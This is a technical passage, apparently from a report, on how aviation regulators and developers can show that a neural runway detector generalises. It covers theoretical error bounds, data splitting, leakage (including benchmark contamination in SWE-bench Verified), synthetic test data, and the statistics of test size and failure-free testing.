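Based on this study, MLEAP warns that many norm-based measures can correlate negatively with generalisation, particularly when the training procedure is noisy. A developer who used one of them to choose between two runway detectors could pick the one with the larger generalisation gap. Measures based on sharpness, meaning how quickly the error rises when the weights are disturbed, did best overall, and the noise and speed of the training procedure also had some predictive value. However, even a measure that ranks networks perfectly may not give the error rate that a regulator needs.

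### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single network with a probability distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior distribution P over possible weights. After training, the developer describes the result as a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights with some random noise added to each. One common form of the bound is

E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

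where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P and how much narrower it has become. If the weights have to take very precise values, Q must be narrow and the divergence is large. If the error stays low when the weights vary a good deal, Q can be wide and the bound improves. This is why bounds of this type are related to sharpness, and why they can give different values for true and random labels.

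Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this type for neural networks. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. One network had a hidden layer of 600 units and about 470,000 weights, far more than the number of training examples. After ordinary training, they adjusted the noise on the weights to get the best bound. The noisy network was wrong on 2.8% of the training digits and 3.4% of the test digits, and the bound on its error was 16.1%. The divergence was about 5,100, so the simple formula above would have given roughly 24%, but they used a sharper version. When they randomised the labels, the bound rose to about 135%.

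The result was a breakthrough for theory, although the bound was still almost five times the test error on a very easy task. The bound also applied to an unusual model, a network that in principle draws new random weights for every image. It did not cover the original network without noise, which had a test error of only 1.8%.

An aircraft manufacturer would want to freeze one set of weights, but a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error over a distribution Q of weights. If the bound shows that this average is at most 2.5%, a single network drawn from Q could still be worse, and the chance that its error is 5% or more could be as high as one half. The manufacturer could instead draw many networks and take a majority vote on each frame. For yes/no decisions, however, the usual theory guarantees only that the vote's error is at most twice the average, or 5%, and the flight computer would have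 to run all of those networks.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, brought the error bounds down much further by training networks directly to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. They guaranteed an error of at most about 1.5% on ten-class handwritten digits and about 16.7% on CIFAR-10. They learned the prior from half or more of the training data and calculated the bound on the rest.

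Training the prior on half the data is legitimate because the prior only has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound. But such a prior is already close to the finished network, so the divergence is small and the other half of the data works much like a test set. In the extreme case, where the posterior Q equals the prior P, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to a bound from held-out data. The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore tight in good part because they resemble a held-out test.

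### Compression and language models

Compression bounds return to counting, but count only short descriptions. If a developer can write a network down in L bits, using a code fixed before training, there are at most 2^L networks of that length. The inequality for M networks then becomes

E_out ≤ E_in + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A network that has learned a real regularity may compress well, but one that has memorised random labels needs enough bits to store them. To guarantee that the runway detector stays within 2 points of its in-sample error at δ = 1%, L can be at most about 109 bits, which is less than four 32-bit weights. A sharper inequality that exploits Model A's low in-sample error would allow about 1,750 bits, or 55 weights, which is still far smaller than any known detector.

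Some bounds for large models are technically not vacuous. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained the first for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, by compressing a small image network to a few hundred kilobytes. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%, slightly better than the 99.9% expected from random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) improved the method in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* and reported a bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 when the prior used no training data. Learning the prior from part of the data lowered the bound to 16.6%.

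For language models, the error usually concerns the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in a restricted, highly compressible form. They could guarantee that its first choice of token was wrong at most 96.4% of the time. Their bound on a probability-based measure of error was somewhat more informative, at about 12.1 bits per token compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. Neither bound applies to the ordinary GPT-2, which was not trained in that form.

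*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that examples are independent, which is false for successive words. Its bound combines the number of weights per training token, the variance of the loss, and the error from storing the weights at lower precision. If developers enlarge the model and the training text together, the first term stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound on the gap gets smaller as models grow, the reverse of the VC picture. But the bound applies to the lower-precision model, and it limits the expected loss on the next token after contexts from the training text. It does not cover new kinds of documents, or whether an assistant's answers are correct after further training.

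Other research tries to cover the specific network that the developer intends to use. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe bounds that hold for every network in the region of weight space that the training algorithm visits. Researchers first extended PAC-Bayes theory to such regions, which depend on the training data, and then refined the complexity term using geometric and topological descriptions of the training path. If the final weights lie in the region, the guarantee applies to them without averaging over random draws. However, the bound has to account for how much information the region contains about the training data, which is hard to calculate for a real training run.

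### EASA's classification and MLEAP's trials

EASA first classified bounds on the generalisation gap for aviation in its 2020 joint report with Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The report groups them by whether they depend on the data and on the learning algorithm. These dependencies largely determine when in a project a developer can calculate each bound.

| CoDANN class | Main example | Earliest time a developer can calculate it |
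|---|---|---|
| Independent of data and algorithm | VC dimension | Once the architecture and number of examples are fixed |
| Dependent on data, independent of algorithm | Rademacher complexity | Once the training data exist |
| Dependent on data and algorithm | PAC-Bayes | After training |

EASA places LM-04 before training, which is a problem because the bounds available then fail for large networks. A developer who wants a better value has to wait until the network is trained, when a test result will soon be available.

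MLEAP extended the classification in 2024 with newer bounds designed for neural networks. It included updated VC and PAC-Bayes results and added compression and distillation, in which a developer analyses a simpler model that imitates the original. It also added bounds based on the gradients along the training path and others based on geometric distances between probability distributions.

The consortium then calculated several bounds, first for small networks that classify pictures of clothing and then for three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and imitating the lookup tables of the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The bounds behaved differently across architectures, so MLEAP was reluctant to generalise from any single method. They were inconclusive for deep networks, but some were precise for moderately sized ones,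 which the consortium took as a reason for confidence that test performance would persist.

The detector in the runway example is a deep network, so MLEAP's more encouraging result does not apply to it. ACAS Xu is a much easier case. It has a few numerical inputs and, like the Collins network, an existing source of correct answers, which reduces the need for a theoretical bound.

MLEAP does not recommend relying on bounds alone, because they depend on assumptions about data quality that the applicant still has to justify. It suggests adding statistical tests, simulation under different scenarios, analysis of the model's errors, and conformal prediction, which uses separate data to attach a range of plausible answers to each output.

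### Adding formal verification results

Walker and Lomuscio propose a different way to get more information from each example. A test on one frame checks only that frame, but formal verification can prove that the network gives the right answer for every input in a region around it. Let Δ be a region where the network provably makes no errors, and let p be the probability that a new input from D falls in Δ. Any errors must then come from inputs outside Δ, which reduces the uncertainty.

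The paper's example has 100 evaluation examples, a measured error of 5%, and δ = 5%. The paper assumes the network was fixed independently of the evaluation examples, so M is 1 and the starting bound adds 12.2 percentage points to the measured error. If the verified region covers about 21% of D, the probability that this bound fails halves to about 2.5%.

The effect on the size of the bound is smaller. With δ kept at 5%, the added term in the paper's formula falls only from 12.2 to about 10.9 points, although the paper treats tighter bounds and higher confidence as equivalent and lists the same percentages for both in its tables. The smaller figure is consistent with a rough estimate that, when errors can occur only in a share 1 − p of D, the uncertainty should shrink to about √(1 − p) times its original size, which here is 0.89. The developer could get the same improvement by collecting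 about 27 more examples.

For a camera system, 27 more independent examples may be much easier to obtain than a proof covering a fifth of all operations. Verification tools typically prove that the answer stays correct for small changes to the pixels of one image. A frame from a new approach will differ from that image in thousands of pixels, so it will almost never lie in that small region. Walker and Lomuscio suggest estimating p by counting how many fresh examples fall in Δ and using a cautious lower limit. If none do, the lower limit is zero and the bound does not improve.

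The paper is theoretical and does not test any networks. Its idea looks more promising for systems with a few numerical inputs, where a verified region could cover a meaningful share of the inputs that occur in real operation.

### What a bound adds to a clean test

Suppose the runway developer has an extra 20,000 independent held-out frames that played no part in training or model selection. The inequality for a single fixed network then shows, with 99% confidence, that the out-of-sample error is at most about 1.1 percentage points above the held-out error. This guarantee applies to the frozen network and needs no measure of complexity. A PAC-Bayes or compression bound gives a larger limit on the error, often for a different model, and relies on the same assumption about future data.

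Defenders of theoretical bounds can reasonably reply that a test set uses up data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue for "self-certified" learning, in which every example contributes both to the final network and to its certificate. If recording each approach requires a flight, holding back a fifth of the recordings is a real loss. But bounds also get worse as data get scarcer. MLEAP's collection of lightning-strike damage contained 28 training images, six validation images and three test images. Three images make a nearly worthless test, but with 28 examples even the inequality for a single fixed network adds 29 percentage points, and allowing for training increases that margin.

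A second reply is that a bound that holds for every candidate network remains valid however the developer chooses among them, unlike the best of many test scores. The developer can get most of this advantage without a theory of deep learning. If fifty networks are finished before anyone opens the test set, setting M = 50 in the simple inequality accounts for the choice among them and raises the margin on 20,000 frames from 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

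The strongest reason to keep working on bounds is scientific. A test result doesn't explain why a network with far more weights than examples should work on new data. PAC-Bayes and compression theory offer at least a partial explanation, which is that training often finds solutions that tolerate noise or have short descriptions. That understanding could lead to better training methods, and perhaps to bounds tight enough for certification. For a large image network today, though, a regulator learns more about the out-of-sample error from a clean test, which supports EASA's suggestion that applicants calculate the LM-04 bound from such a test.

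## How in-sample and out-of-sample tests are designed

A test on held-out data gives better evidence of generalisation than today's theoretical bounds only if developers choose, divide and protect the data well. Developers also test networks on the data used to train them. These in-sample tests reveal faults that developers should fix before running the held-out test, but they cannot replace it.

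### What in-sample tests can find

The first use of an in-sample test is to detect underfitting. Model B is wrong on 6,000 of its 100,000 training frames (6%). EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that contains the LM objectives, requires applicants to analyse such errors and deal with any systematic ones. If 4,000 of B's errors were on frames taken more than two miles from the runway, the engineers might conclude that the camera gives the network too few pixels at that distance.

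Some frames are hard for anyone to label correctly, so an error rate should be compared with the lowest achievable one. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which European space agencies and companies wrote for their own projects, recommends estimating that minimum from how well human experts or existing software do the same task. If a second team of annotators disagreed with the labels on 5% of the frames, Model B's 6% error rate would be close to the minimum.

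In-sample tests also help to find wrong labels. If a trained network's output disagrees with the label on a training frame, the label may be wrong, especially if software produced it. Gariel and colleagues first drew boxes around other aircraft automatically, using radar and the positions those aircraft broadcast. The broadcasts and the camera calibration were not always accurate, so some boxes needed correcting by hand. But a low training error does not prove that the labels are right, because large networks can memorise even random labels.

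The third use is to verify the network after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. They can feed the same frames to both versions and check that the outputs agree within a tolerance set beforehand. Training frames are suitable for this comparison, which does not need labels. The engineers should compare the outputs frame by frame, because two versions with equal error rates can fail on different frames. For example, if each version failed on 200 of 10,000 frames and only 150 of those failures were shared, the converted network would fail on 50 frames that the original got right.

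Testing a network's conversion to lower precision only on training frames may make the conversion look safer than it is. Rounding usually changes a decision only when the network's score is close to a threshold, and scores tend to be further from the threshold on frames the network trained on. The comparison between the original and converted networks should therefore include new frames. Engineers can also search for inputs on which the two networks disagree. The ECSS handbook describes TensorFuzz, a tool that does this by altering inputs.

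None of these checks can show that a model generalises. A program that stored all 100,000 training frames with their labels would have an in-sample error of zero, which is better than Model A's, but it could not find a runway in any new frame.

### Fixing the pass mark first

For an out-of-sample test, the developer first decides how to measure errors and what result counts as a pass. Developers usually score object detectors by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box is the right size but a quarter of its width too far left, it scores 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. That box would pass with a threshold of 0.5 but fail with one of 0.7, so a developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could turn a failure into a pass without changing the network.

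One overall error rate is rarely enough for a pass mark. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 test frames show no runway, and that a detector reports a runway in every frame, with a perfect box wherever there is one. Its total error is only 5%, although it gives a false alarm on every empty frame. The ECSS handbook warns against using accuracy on such unbalanced data. It recommends precision (the share of reported runways that are real) when false alarms matter most, and recall (the share of real runways that the detector finds) when misses do. Both look good in this example, at 95% and 100%, so the pass mark also needs a separate limit on false alarms in frames without a runway.

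An average score can also hide differences in performance by distance. Gariel and colleagues tested their aircraft detector on 379 images and reported an average precision, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 79%. When they divided the images into four distance bands up to 1,500 metres, the detector did better on near aircraft than on far ones. Their network was only a demonstration, but an applicant who expected this pattern would set a pass mark for each band before the test. The pass mark should also include the required level of confidence, since that determines how much test data the developer needs.

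### Choosing what has to be new

Next, the developer decides whether the test needs new frames, new landing approaches or new runways. In the runway example, the developer could hold out 20,000 frames in any of these ways.

| What the developer keeps apart | Held-out data | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 20,000 random frames from all 200 approaches | Does the detector work on other moments of flights it trained on? |
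| Approaches | 40 whole approaches, two to each runway | Does it work on new flights to known runways? |
| Runways | All 40 approaches to four runways | Does it work on runways it has never seen? |

Splitting the data at random by frame provides almost no useful evidence for certification. If a fifth of the frames go into the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one nearly identical neighbour in the training set.

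The split by approach is suitable if the developer wants approval only for the 20 airfields in the recordings, but two approaches flown on the same afternoon share light and weather, so it is safer to keep all flights from one day on the same side of the split. If the developer wants approval for paved runways across Europe, the test needs runways that are not in the training data. Parallel runways at one airport have the same surroundings, so the whole airport should go on one side of the split. The 20,000 frames in this test come from only four runways, so they are weaker evidence than 20,000 independent samples would be.

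The developer can answer the second and third questions with one network by holding out every approach to four runways and two approaches to each of the other 16. If the error were 2% on the new approaches and 7% on the new runways, the detector would probably be relying partly on local features, such as a familiar road beside the runway. Reporting only the 2% would be accurate but insufficient for a Europe-wide approval, which would cover runways the network had not seen in training.

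### Splitting, guarding and using the test set

The remaining data go into the training and validation sets. As a guide for data sets of fewer than 10,000 samples, the ECSS handbook gives common splits of 80–10–10 or 70–20–10 per cent for training, validation and testing. For data sets above a million samples, it lists 98–1–1 as appropriate. These percentages are based on the number of samples, which can mislead when many samples come from the same place. Filming the same approaches at more than ten times the frame rate would give the developer over a million frames but still only 20 runways, and 1% of those would be less than one runway for testing.

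The validation set needs the same kind of split as the test set. If it contained random frames from the training approaches, the developer would tend to pick the network that had memorised those approaches best. The weakness would then show up only in the final test, and fixing it could require a new test set.

Someone other than the development team should control the test data. Gariel and colleagues would prefer an independent party to collect and assemble it. At a minimum, they want the test images to come from separate flights, and a way to verify that none was used in training. They track each image by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Comparing hashes finds exact copies but misses neighbouring frames and recompressed images, because their hashes differ. To catch those, the developer could search for unusually similar images, a method EASA already suggests for comparing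 data sets.

The independent party can keep the images and labels, run the frozen detector, and return only the results that the test plan specifies. This prevents an engineer from looking at the failed frames and designing a fix for them. The team also learns less from a failure than it would from the images, but developers can get that information from the validation set instead.

According to the ECSS handbook, developers should use the test set only once, on the best candidate. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) allows tests of several models, but only under careful control, because uncontrolled comparisons can invalidate the performance guarantee. In EASA's process, the applicant uses the test set a second time, on the converted network. This does little harm if the applicant only wants to confirm the earlier result, but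 an applicant who tries several conversions and keeps the one with the best score is using the test set as a validation set.

A regulator can tell these cases apart only from a record of every use. For each run, the log should identify the exact network and data version, who saw the results, and what the team changed afterwards. It should include failed and abandoned runs, which a developer would be tempted to leave out. EASA requires applicants to keep all three data sets under configuration control, which means identifying every version and recording every change. Gariel and colleagues also store the code version, random seeds, data sets and scores for each model, so they can retrain a network and get a byte-for-byte identical file.

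### Cross-validation

Holding out four of only 20 runways removes a fifth of them from training, and the result may depend heavily on which four the developer picks. Cross-validation reduces both problems. The developer divides the runways into five groups of four, trains a network on four of the groups, and tests it on the fifth. This is repeated until each group has been used once for testing. The average of the five errors estimates the error on new runways for networks trained this way, and their spread shows how much the result varies from group to group.

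This makes cross-validation a good tool for choosing an architecture or a training method. EASA lists it as one way to estimate the bias and variance of a family of models, and the ECSS handbook suggests it for data sets too small to split three ways.

Cross-validation is weaker as evidence for final acceptance because it tests five networks, none of which will be installed on the aircraft. The developer would normally train the final network on all 20 runways, which leaves no runway to test it on. That network will probably be at least as good as the other five, since it has more data, but training is partly random and one run can turn out badly. The five results also aren't independent, because any two networks share 12 of their 16 training runways. Developers usually run cross-validation many times while improving the design, so the best average score is likely to be too optimistic.

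For very small data sets, there may be no good alternative to cross-validation. If a developer had only 40 images, a 10% test set would contain four, and cross-validation over all 40 would provide more evidence about the training method. But an applicant who relied on it for acceptance would have to argue separately that the final training run was typical. Applicants who can collect new data would do better to use cross-validation during development and then test the finished network on a few runways recorded afterwards.

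### How leakage happens

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches training or model selection. It usually makes the held-out error too low, and it is hard to detect from the test result alone. According to the ECSS handbook, the typical symptom is a suspiciously good test score followed by poor performance in service.

Test data can leak into training when neighbouring frames fall on both sides of a split, or when the developer copies rare examples to balance the data before splitting it. Suppose the developer has few snow frames, duplicates each one so that it appears ten times, and then sends a random fifth of the data to the test set. The chance that all ten copies of a frame land on the same side is about 11%, so about 89% of the snow frames would appear in both the training and test sets. The developer can avoid this by splitting first and copying only within the training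 set.

Preparing the data can leak information more subtly. Developers often rescale images using the darkest and brightest values in the data set. If they calculate those values from all the recordings, the test frames influence the training. They should calculate the values from the training frames only and apply them unchanged to the test frames, as the aircraft will have to do with new images in service.

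In a third form, the data contain information that will not exist in service. If the flight-test recorder printed the distance to the runway in a corner of each frame, the network could learn to read the number and use it to predict the size of the box. Test frames from the same recorder would show the number too, so even a perfect split by runway would not reveal the problem.

Time order can also matter. Suppose an airport repaints its runway markings in July, the test flights take place in August, and the training set includes flights from September. Training would already have included the new markings, whereas in service the network will always encounter changes made after training. Reserving the most recent recordings for testing avoids this problem.

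Published research contains many such mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They sorted the errors into eight types, from having no separate test set to using test data that depend on the training data. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The advantage disappeared after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Their survey collected known cases, so it does not measure how common leakage is in general, but it shows that expert authors and reviewers often miss it. This is a good reason for regulators to examine the data split themselves.

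### Leakage in a language-model benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of language models, provides a recent example of leakage. It contains 500 programming problems, each based on an issue report from one of 12 public Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original repairs can easily end up in the model's training data.

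OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports an audit from February 2026. OpenAI had noticed that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these problems required a parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and connected it with a later version of the software.

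OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked the questions, so for the clearest cases OpenAI used a further model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

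The audit is strong evidence that some test problems were in the training data of all three models. It does not show how many problems each model had seen or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, which tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

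OpenAI also found errors in the benchmark. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some problems had tests that required a function name the description never mentioned. A model that failed these 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Because faulty tests lower scores and leakage raises them, we cannot tell how much of a score near the top of the range reflects programming ability.

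The runway developer could have the same problem. Many teams start from a network that someone else has trained on public images, as Gariel and colleagues did with COCO, a large photo collection. If the test images have been online, carefully splitting the developer's own recordings does not rule out leakage. EASA lets applicants who use ready-made models rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training evidence, but requires them to prepare their own test set. That test set should contain only unpublished recordings.

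### Simulated and altered images as test data

Real approaches are expensive to record, and some conditions are too dangerous to fly in on purpose. Developers therefore want to add artificial images, either by altering real frames or by generating new ones.

A developer can make a network less sensitive to changes in brightness, rotation or blur by training it on altered frames, known as augmented data. The ECSS handbook excludes augmented data from the test set. This makes sense for an acceptance test, because ten altered versions of one frame still show one runway on one approach, so they increase the sample size without adding new cases. Altered frames are useful in a separate robustness test, which checks whether blur or noise changes the output.

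Generated images can show runways that the developer never visited. *LARD* (2023), an open data set for detecting runways during landing, consists mainly of synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. *LARD* uses an approach cone, the region from which an aircraft on a normal landing could see the runway, to decide which images could occur in practice. The data set includes airports in urban and rural areas and different times of day. It has only 103 labelled images from real landing videos, because labelling them by hand took so long. Generated images are much easier to label, because software can calculate the correct box from the positions of the virtual camera and the runway.

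*LARD* includes a real landing image next to its synthetic replica. The two look much alike, but a network may depend on textures or edges that people do not notice. A developer who wants to use synthetic frames for acceptance should compare how the detector behaves on both kinds. The developer can generate a synthetic frame to match each real frame from approaches with recorded camera positions, then run the frozen detector on every pair. Similar error rates are not enough. If the detector failed on 20 of 1,000 real frames and 20 of their synthetic twins, but failed on both frames in only four pairs, the simulator would be a poor guide to which situations are dangerous.

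The comparison also has to cover the conditions that the developer wants to test. A good match on dry runways at noon is weak evidence of a good match for glare from a wet runway at dusk. This especially limits synthetic tests in conditions too rare or dangerous to record, which is where developers most need them. The ECSS handbook describes the differences between high-fidelity spacecraft simulators and real data as generally very limited, though hard to quantify. Those simulators often run the actual flight software and model known physics. It is harder to justify assuming such small differences for the runway detector, because a rendered landscape has to imitate weather, light, surfaces and the camera.

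Using one generator for both training and testing adds another risk, because the network can learn that generator's peculiarities. *LARD 2.0* (2026) combines images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and flight simulators, so a developer could check for this by training on one source and testing on another. A large rise in error would show that the network depended on the first source. A small rise would be weaker evidence that the network generalises to real images, since all the sources might lack the same real effects, such as dirt on the lens.

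Synthetic tests are therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the detector misses runways in simulated fog, engineers have a specific weakness to investigate with real images. Finding every runway is evidence of how it will perform in real fog only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. Developers should also report real and synthetic results separately. If the detector makes 10 errors on 100 real frames and 99 on 9,900 synthetic ones, its combined error rate is about 1.1%, but its error rate on real frames is 10%.

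## How much a clean test can prove

Suppose the test frames represent the intended operation, no information about them reached training, and the runway developer fixed the pass mark in advance. The held-out error is then an unbiased estimate of the out-of-sample error, but another test set of the same size would have given a slightly different figure. The size of the difference depends mainly on the number of independent cases in the test, which is often far smaller than the number of images.

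### Confidence intervals for the held-out error

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the simplest theoretical bound, also has a two-sided form. For one frozen network and n independent test frames, it limits the chance that the held-out error is too high or too low by ε or more:

P(|E_test − E_out| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of frames the developer needs:

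n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin ε of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence (δ = 5%), n is about 18,400 frames. Because n is inversely proportional to ε², reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points requires a hundred times as many frames, about 1.84 million.

The formula holds for any error rate, so it overstates the number of frames needed when errors are rare. If the detector's true error is 2%, about 750 independent frames give a margin of roughly 1 point. The developer can't rely on this when planning the test, because the error is still unknown, but can report a narrower interval once the results are in. The usual choice is the exact binomial interval, which contains every error rate that would make the observed number of errors reasonably likely. Fifteen errors in 750 frames give an interval from about 1.1% to 3.3%.

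To show that a detector meets a requirement, the upper end of the interval must fall below the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and the test has 1,000 independent frames. A detector with an error rate of exactly 2% would make 20 errors on average, and would make 12 or fewer in under 5% of tests. The pass mark for 95% confidence is therefore 12 errors, or 1.2%. A detector with a true error rate of 1.5% meets the requirement but would pass only about one test in four. With 10,000 frames, the pass mark rises to about 1.76%, and that detector would pass about 98% of the time. Both tests give a detector at the 2% limit less than a 5% chance of passing, so the larger test mainly helps developers whose detectors meet the requirement.

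### Using one test set many times

A developer whose network fails the test, perhaps through bad luck, will want to try another. If the developer fixes 1,000 candidates before anyone opens the test set and then picks the best, the earlier correction for M networks applies, and n = ln(2 × 1,000/δ)/(2ε²), or about 53,000 frames. That is less than three times as many as for one network, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

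This calculation fails when developers design later candidates in response to earlier scores. As an extreme example, suppose the task is only to decide whether a frame contains a runway, and half of the 1,000 test frames contain one. A developer writes 501 programs that answer at random, submits each for scoring, and reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%. A majority vote of the resulting programs will be right on about 71% of the test frames but only about half of new frames. If the developer had fixed all these candidates in advance, their scores would probably all have been within 7 points of the truth. The vote's score is 21 points off because the developer combined the small amount of information about the test labels that each of the 501 scores revealed.

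Nobody builds runway detectors like this, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that ordinary work has the same structure. Developers use held-out scores to tune settings, choose input features and decide when to stop training. How much harm this does in practice has to be measured, but the worst case is easy to calculate. A series of 1,000 pass-or-fail answers can come out in 2^1000 ways, and the developer might have built a different network in response to each. Putting that number into the formula raises the requirement from 53,000 frames to about 3.5 million.

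The calculation also suggests releasing less information as a remedy. Suppose an independent tester reports only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends with the first pass. The second network can then depend on the test set only through the first one's failure, and the third only through the first two failures. Only one sequence of results leads to each attempt, so five attempts count as five candidates fixed in advance and need about 26,500 frames, compared with 92,000 for five separate test sets. This advantage disappears if the tester also reveals the scores or the failed frames.

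Dwork and colleagues developed this idea into two procedures for reusing test data. In SparseValidate, developers can ask any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, and the guarantee stays strong as long as one of the two answers is rare. For example, if developers ask up to 1,000 questions and testing stops after ten unfavourable answers, the formula gives about 288,000 frames instead of 3.5 million. The other procedure, Thresholdout, compares a model's average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, developers learn only that. If not, they receive the held-out average with random noise added, which makes the exact held-out labels hard to reconstruct. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, but the number of times it can catch overfitting grows only with the square of that number. *The Generic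 Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a mechanism for a wider range of hypotheses.

These procedures suit a validation set, which developers may consult thousands of times. For final acceptance, which should allow only a few attempts, a fresh test set is easier for a regulator to check and requires no assumption about what leaked. However, it means paying for new flights, and the next calculation shows that a useful test needs many of them.

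### What correlated frames are worth

Suppose the developer flies 200 new approaches purely for testing and records 500 frames on each. The test set has 100,000 frames, but if low sun blinds the detector on one frame it will probably do so on the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two frames of the same approach. With ρ = 0.3, the 100,000 frames carry as much information about the average error as 660 independent ones.

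With a correlation of 0.3, a detector with a 2% error that fails on one frame has about a 31% chance of also failing on another frame from the same approach. The margin around the 2% grows from about 0.09 percentage points to about 1.1. Recording faster hardly helps, because each approach provides the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent frames, or about 3.3. Ten times as many frames per approach would raise the effective sample only from 664 to 666. Ten times as many approaches would raise it to more than 6,600.

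The same correction applies to the earlier plan of holding out 40 of the original approaches. Their 20,000 frames would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones, so a held-out error of 2% would be compatible with a true error from under 0.5% to about 6%. Even this estimate is optimistic if the detector is meant for new runways, because the frames must then be clustered by runway rather than by approach.

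Real test sets can be much smaller. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), engineers from the autonomous-flight company Xwing and a Stanford researcher describe a runway detector whose test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. They split the data by landing, but if errors within a flight had a correlation of 0.3, the 3,488 images would provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones.

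Applicants can estimate ρ from the results by comparing how much error rates vary between approaches with how much they would vary by chance. They can also avoid needing ρ by calculating one error rate per approach and treating the 200 rates as the data. A confidence interval that counts frames as independent is too narrow, and a regulator can detect this problem by asking how many flights the frames came from.

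### When a test finds no failures

For safety, the more natural unit is often the whole approach. Count an approach as a failure if the detector never gives the pilot a usable box, and suppose this happens with probability p. The chance of n independent approaches without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, a failure-free test is good evidence that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

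n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p.

Two hundred approaches without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5% per approach. One failure among the 200 would raise that limit to about 2.35%.

A developer also needs a detector whose true failure rate is well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. Even at a tenth of the limit, the detector would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once during the test.

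Durand and colleagues assign their runway detector assurance level C and, in an illustrative analysis, allow one failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing by testing alone that the detector meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline had 35 aircraft making more than 400 flights a week. If every flight carried the camera and yielded one usable approach, the test would take about 75 weeks. A large operator could do this, provided the network stayed unchanged throughout and someone checked every result.

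The most critical aircraft systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the same rule, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that such a strict requirement is reasonable. Even when a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

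Conventional software has the same problem, as two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, showed in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

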